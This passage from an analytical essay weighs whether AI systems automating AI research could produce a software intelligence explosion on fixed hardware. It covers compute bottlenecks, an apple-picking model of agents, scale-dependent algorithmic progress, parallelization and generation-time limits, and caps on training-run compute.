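The 49 percent is probably too high as an overall forecast with fixed hardware, because the model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out limits on the compute for experiments and for training new models.

### When experiments are the limit

If progress comes mainly from search, a large supply of AI researchers may spend most of its time waiting for chips. How much this matters depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort F as a mixture of research compute K and labour L:

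F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The constant γ sets the weight of compute, and σ measures how easily labour and compute replace each other. Suppose γ is one half, compute stays at 1 and labour grows from 1 to 100. Research effort rises about 30-fold if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, it rises 1.98-fold, and adding more labour can't raise it more than twofold.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from staffing and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that labour's share of the cost fell. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour can replace compute easily.

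Their other version counts experiments near the size of the company's largest models, since small experiments may be poor predictors of large ones. The price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages, yet labour's share fell, so companies seem to have needed the experiments whatever they cost. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more labour adds nothing without more experiments, and an explosion on fixed compute would require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, partly because human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

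The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the compute terms cancel in the second version. Its σ then depends only on how headcount changed with relative wages, for a given company and amount of training compute, so it is weak evidence for a claim about experiments.

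The disagreement is about what happens when better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training. Eth and Davidson point out that if researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. But in Whitfill and Wu's second version, the same improvement also makes the best model better, so fixed hardware allows no more experiments near the frontier than before.

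Extrapolating from small runs could speed up automated research. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But a thousandfold saving is a one-time gain unless researchers keep getting better at extrapolating. Agents' results so far also suggest some caution, since the winning programs from *Auto-Research Arena* fell behind the starting program when the training runs were six times as long.

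Choosing experiments better has a similar effect. Claude Opus 5.5's advantage over experts in *TasteVal* is equivalent to having about 2.3 times as much research compute, and it would have to keep growing to offset a permanent limit on chips. Cunningham (2025), in the draft *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, says this requires good ideas to follow a pattern AI can learn, in which case AI could help a great deal. If they lie at random among bad ones, AI can't help, because only testing reveals which are good. Neighbouring designs in machine learning resemble each other, so there is some pattern to learn, and the truth is probably between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

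### Working through the backlog

If progress is mainly recombination, automated research could move very fast at first. This is sometimes called the "innovation overhang" argument. Published computer science and neuroscience contain many old ideas that nobody has combined with newer ones or tried on modern hardware. Automated researchers could test them systematically, and even a low success rate would produce many useful methods.

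If research compute is fixed, the overhang speeds up progress less than its size suggests. If researchers already have more ideas than chips to test them on, agents that produce more ideas only add to the backlog. Agents can still help by writing code faster, avoiding failed runs and choosing better ideas to test. Tests that need little compute would go quickly, but combinations that need large training runs would have to wait.

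Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give a simple account of what happens as agents use up the gains they can find. The possible improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but agents can reach only a share λ, although they pick those more cheaply. If A is spending on agents and H is spending on people, the share of apples left is

λe^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ)e^(−hH)

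where a and h are the rates at which agents and people find apples for each unit of spending. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second the high ones.

Suppose agents can reach 40 percent of the apples and find them ten times as fast as people do, with a = 1 and h = 0.1 for each million dollars.

| Spending | Picked by agents alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
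| $1 million | 25% | 10% |
| $5 million | 40% | 39% |
| $10 million | 40% | 63% |

People overtake the agents just after $5 million of spending. With $10 million, the best plan is to spend the first $1.8 million on agents and the rest on people, which picks 71 percent of the apples. Progress jumps while the agents are in use and then returns to its old rate, at which each further million spent on people picks about 10 percent of the remaining apples.

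The apple-picking model differs from the feedback model in how it describes the state of the software. Eth and Davidson summarize that state in one number, so a doubling from tuning counts the same as a doubling from a deep change. In the apple-picking model, it matters which gains are left. An agent that starts after another agent has finished will find little, even if the software could still improve a lot.

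There is reasonably good evidence for this pattern in agents from early 2026. Cunningham (2026) observes in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, so returns to spending on them fall steeply. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents' work on well-studied optimization problems is worth between a week and a month of professional effort, and a second run of the same agent adds less. But the limit moves, and in Prime Intellect's contest a few months later, Claude Fable 5 was still finding improvements after a week.

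Each new generation of models can therefore start another jump, and the jumps can feed one another. Cunningham and Shetty's condition for this is

f(λ)β > 1

where f(λ) is the density of apples just above the agents' present reach and β is how much each apple picked adds to their reach. Suppose an extra unit of reach exposes two apples and each adds 0.3 units. The product is 0.6, so later generations add 0.6 units, then 0.36, and the total never exceeds 2.5. If the same unit exposes five apples, the product is 1.5 and each generation gains more than the last.

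Under the recombination explanation, the speed of automated research depends on how many good combinations lie slightly beyond what current agents can find, which nobody has measured. Successful combinations also become parts for new ones, as in Weitzman's model, so new combinations can become available as agents work through the existing ones. Cunningham and Shetty leave out this effect and any shortage of compute for experiments, and they call the dynamic version of their model a proof of concept.

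### Progress without larger runs

If the largest gains grow with training compute, some of the progress that seems to come from research comes from larger training runs. In a software intelligence explosion, training runs by definition stop growing.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to estimate how much compute growth affected efficiency gains. With compute growing as it actually did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

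Even the slower rate overstates typical progress, because nearly all of it comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Forethought quotes a 28-fold gain from that switch at 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the trend implies about 60-fold at 10¹⁸. That leaves a gain of about 2.6-fold from all other improvements over eight years, or one doubling in nearly six years. The calculation covers only pretraining loss and leaves out most of the gains from better data, so it can't show that progress at constant compute would be that slow today. It also relies on the long extrapolation used to estimate the transformer's gain.

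Halving the rate of progress also halves r, as Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out. That could determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 79 percent as long as the last, but if r is 0.75, each takes 26 percent longer. Scaling r by the ratio of 7 to 13 months would lower Ho and Whitfill's central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 down to about 0.6 to 1.0, and Tadepalli's from 1.07 to about 0.6.

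Eth and Davidson suspected something like this before the measurements appeared. They noted that researchers may have been picking the easiest improvements at each new scale of compute, and that with fixed hardware they would have no new scales. Partly for this reason, they cut their estimate of r from 1–4 to 0.5–2, so applying the full correction to the lower range would count part of it twice.

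Larger budgets could also have the opposite effect, because they make good scale-dependent methods easier to notice. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, a badly built one would still beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100 instead of 1,000, too large a gap for careful tuning of the LSTM to hide. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the advantage is only sixfold, and a clumsy first attempt could easily have lost it. Forethought argues that growth in compute therefore partly substitutes for research judgment, and that it opens up new pools of methods that are worthless at smaller scales.

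If a software explosion begins when training runs have reached, say, 10³² FLOP, AI researchers might find many methods that nobody could have found at 10²⁷. Past progress at constant compute would then be a poor guide to how fast they could go. But experiments at the size of the largest runs are so expensive that developers can run very few of them. That expense leaves such methods undiscovered, and it would also slow the search for them unless AI researchers can recognize the good ones from smaller runs.

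Better data is a partial way around the limit. Ho suggests that an explosion might be possible just by building better environments for reinforcement learning, and Patel and Han's results make it plausible that data matters more than model design. But the gain from data could also depend on scale, and much of it has come from extracting what people already know. Forethought argues in its paper on data bottlenecks that improvement gets harder once AI has to produce data better than anything people have made.

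According to that paper, this slows an explosion without stopping it, because every later step is harder by about the same factor. If each doubling in the fast toy case took 50 percent longer, the first three would take 3, 2.25 and 1.7 months instead of 2, 1.5 and 1.1, so each would still be shorter than the one before. The paper's conclusion is right if the factor stays constant, but a factor that grew with each step would lower r.

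### Waiting for a new idea

If a few new ideas account for most progress, the pace of automated research depends on whether AI can produce them. In *InnovationEval*, the agents could not match one recent human method, though newer models may do better.

The speedup depends heavily on whether AI accelerates finding ideas, developing them, or both. Suppose decisive ideas arrive at random, on average once every five years, and each takes another two years to develop. If AI only makes development ten times as fast, the average cycle falls from 7 years to 5.2, so progress is about 1.35 times as fast. If AI only finds ideas ten times as often, the cycle falls to 2.5 years. If it does both, the cycle falls to 0.7 years.

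Random arrivals would also make the timing of new ideas very hard to forecast. At an average of one idea every five years, the chance of an arrival in the next year is 18 percent, and the chance of none in the next five years is 37 percent. Even at ten times that rate, the chance of none within a year is 14 percent. Because the arrivals are independent, a long wait doesn't mean that an idea is due. Months of small gains from automated research would therefore be little evidence of whether AI was about to produce a large one.

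New ideas may also be harder for AI to use than old ones. Forethought's paper on data bottlenecks calls this a "paradigm tax". Models understand transformers from a huge number of tutorials, discussions and codebases, and none of that exists for a method invented last week. An AI system could write up its discovery, but current models learn much less from a few documents than people do. Fable 5 failed to match SDPO even when given the paper, which is consistent with this worry. Developers could help models learn each new method by generating varied training examples of it, which would take some compute and time.

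Steven Byrnes expects a different kind of new idea to lead to a sudden takeoff. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he describes an old dispute about machine learning. One view, which he loosely associates with the researcher Paul Christiano, is that people who try to do something in machine learning soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other is that large gains remain that take thousands of person-years to find.

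Byrnes favours the first view. He reads the history of language models as support for it, because he thinks their core learning algorithm has improved little. He connects these slow gains to a sudden takeoff because he expects a future kind of AI to replace language models. If developers soon get near the ceiling of any new approach, there will be little time between its first working version and a very powerful one.

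He adds two reasons why the new approach could progress faster than language models did. He expects its abilities not to depend on training data, so nobody would have to spend years improving datasets. He also expects it to need very little compute to go from untrained to human-level ability, so researchers could test changes quickly.

The premise is the weak point of Byrnes's argument, because his expectations about the new approach come from his other work, and he says the analogy with language models isn't strong evidence. The speedrun also fits the second view better than the first. Brunborg's record came after more than two years of tuning, so entrants had not been near the ceiling. Still, Byrnes's argument shows why slow progress within one approach is poor evidence that AI progress will stay slow.

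### How short a round can get

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, questions the feedback model's assumption that a larger research workforce always speeds up progress. When two teams make the same discovery, it counts only once, and part of every training run has to wait for earlier parts to finish. There is a limit to how many researchers can do useful work at once, and only better tools for dividing and combining the work can raise it.

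Trammell distinguishes cases by how fast those tools improve. If they keep up with growth in the number of AI researchers, the usual model holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. A historical estimate of r can't show which case applies.

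This problem should affect a backlog of known combinations least, since agents can test thousands of pairs in parallel. It should most affect a chain of new ideas in which each builds on the last. Current agents also tend to think alike, as Prime Intellect's contest showed. Trammell suggests measuring the problem by giving a fixed task, such as improving nanoGPT training, to larger and larger groups of agents.

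Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds a limit based on generation time, which is how long the loop takes to complete one round. Progress can reach a vertical asymptote, or singularity, only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, so generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If generation time has a minimum above zero, there is no singularity, however much each round achieves.

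In the fast toy case, suppose each doubling of efficiency takes one round and no round can take less than a month. The first three doublings still take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, but the rest take a month each. After eight months, efficiency is 64 times its starting level instead of infinite. It then continues to double every month, which is very fast but steady exponential growth.

Growth can also keep accelerating without a singularity. If efficiency rises by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the month after, and so on, it grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. The standard equation in this literature, dA/dt = kA^r, cannot represent such growth, because every r above 1 gives a singularity. Here r is the exponent on the level of AI, which differs from the returns to research. In the toy model, returns of 2 correspond to an exponent of 1.5, and both equal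 1 at the threshold.

Training runs are the most obvious reason there might be a minimum time between model generations. They can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Eth and Davidson think developers could shorten them by using part of each efficiency gain for speed. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the model. According to the Dynamics paper, generation times could fall a lot, but it is very unlikely that they could approach zero. That seems right, but the limit matters less than it sounds, because even a tenfold acceleration would fit ten years of progress into one, whatever the shape of the curve.

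### Where the forecasts disagree

Eth and Davidson think a software intelligence explosion is at least decently likely once AI can do all AI research, even if hardware is held constant. They accept that fixed compute lowers r, but expect AI researchers to find ways around much of the shortage. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, guess that there is a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20 percent chance that they will compress more than ten.

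Ho starts from faster software progress than Eth and Davidson do, which favours an explosion, but he still leans against one. He argues that in most models, researchers get credit for gains that came from larger training runs. He thinks improvements that greatly raise ability without more training compute are probably hard to find, or researchers would have found them already. He still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in one year at about 15 percent. His disagreement with Eth and Davidson is therefore mostly about training compute, and experiments at larger scales could narrow it.

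Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, drop the condition that hardware stays fixed. In their model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if the software loop alone does not. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. This result can hold even if Ho is right about software on fixed hardware.

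The Dynamics paper differs from all of these models more on the shape of an explosion than on its likelihood. It predicts that growth will accelerate while the generation time falls, settle into a fast exponential once the generation time stops falling, and level off as AI approaches some limit. It also argues that a few measurements of r above or below 1 can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because the returns may change later.

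### Capping the largest training runs

Some proposals for slowing AI would limit the compute used in any one training run. Whether that would work depends on where progress comes from. One draft international agreement that Forethought discusses sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. It also restricts research on algorithms, because its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, which would soon undermine the limit.

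If most gains depend on scale, the compute cap would remain effective for longer. If better methods double training efficiency every 7 months, a run at the cap in five years would match one using 380 times as much compute with today's methods. With a doubling every 13 months, it would match one using about 25 times as much. The 13-month rate comes from runs at 10¹⁸ FLOP and may not apply at 10²⁴, but slower gains under the cap would clearly weaken the case for restricting research as well as compute.

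*AI 2040*, another proposal that Forethought discusses, takes the opposite approach. It would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing progress in algorithms. This looks worse on the same assumption, because larger runs would make good scale-dependent methods easy to spot, and it would be difficult to keep people from finding them.

If progress comes mostly from recombination, a cap on the size of single runs would not affect most of the work. Agents could still work through the backlog by testing small changes in minutes on one chip. The cap would block only the combinations whose value appears in larger runs.

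If search dominates, a cap on the size of training runs could speed up research at the permitted scale. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the number of experiments near the frontier is research compute divided by training compute. If a cap fixed the size of the largest runs while research compute kept growing fourfold a year, the number of full-sized experiments would also grow fourfold a year. To limit search, a government would have to restrict the total compute that companies use for research.

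If a new idea leads to AI that needs little compute, as Byrnes expects, the cap would have almost no effect. But a cap could delay the discovery of an idea by years if it helps only at large scale.

The forecasts also differ on what a cap on the size of training runs would do. In Ho's view, it would remove a main source of progress. In Eth and Davidson's model, an explosion needs no growth in hardware, so a cap would not prevent one. They suggest watching the pace of software progress directly. For example, companies could commit not to let AI push that pace beyond five times its recent level without specific precautions. In the model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, companies under a cap could still spend their growing income on more AI researchers and experiments.

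If the size of a run is fixed while the stock of chips grows, each run can finish sooner, which would shorten the generation time and speed up the loop. Four times the chips could cut a three-month run to about three weeks if the work divides perfectly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists restrictions that act on speed directly, such as a limit on how much capability may rise each month, or a compulsory pause whenever a model reaches a set level.
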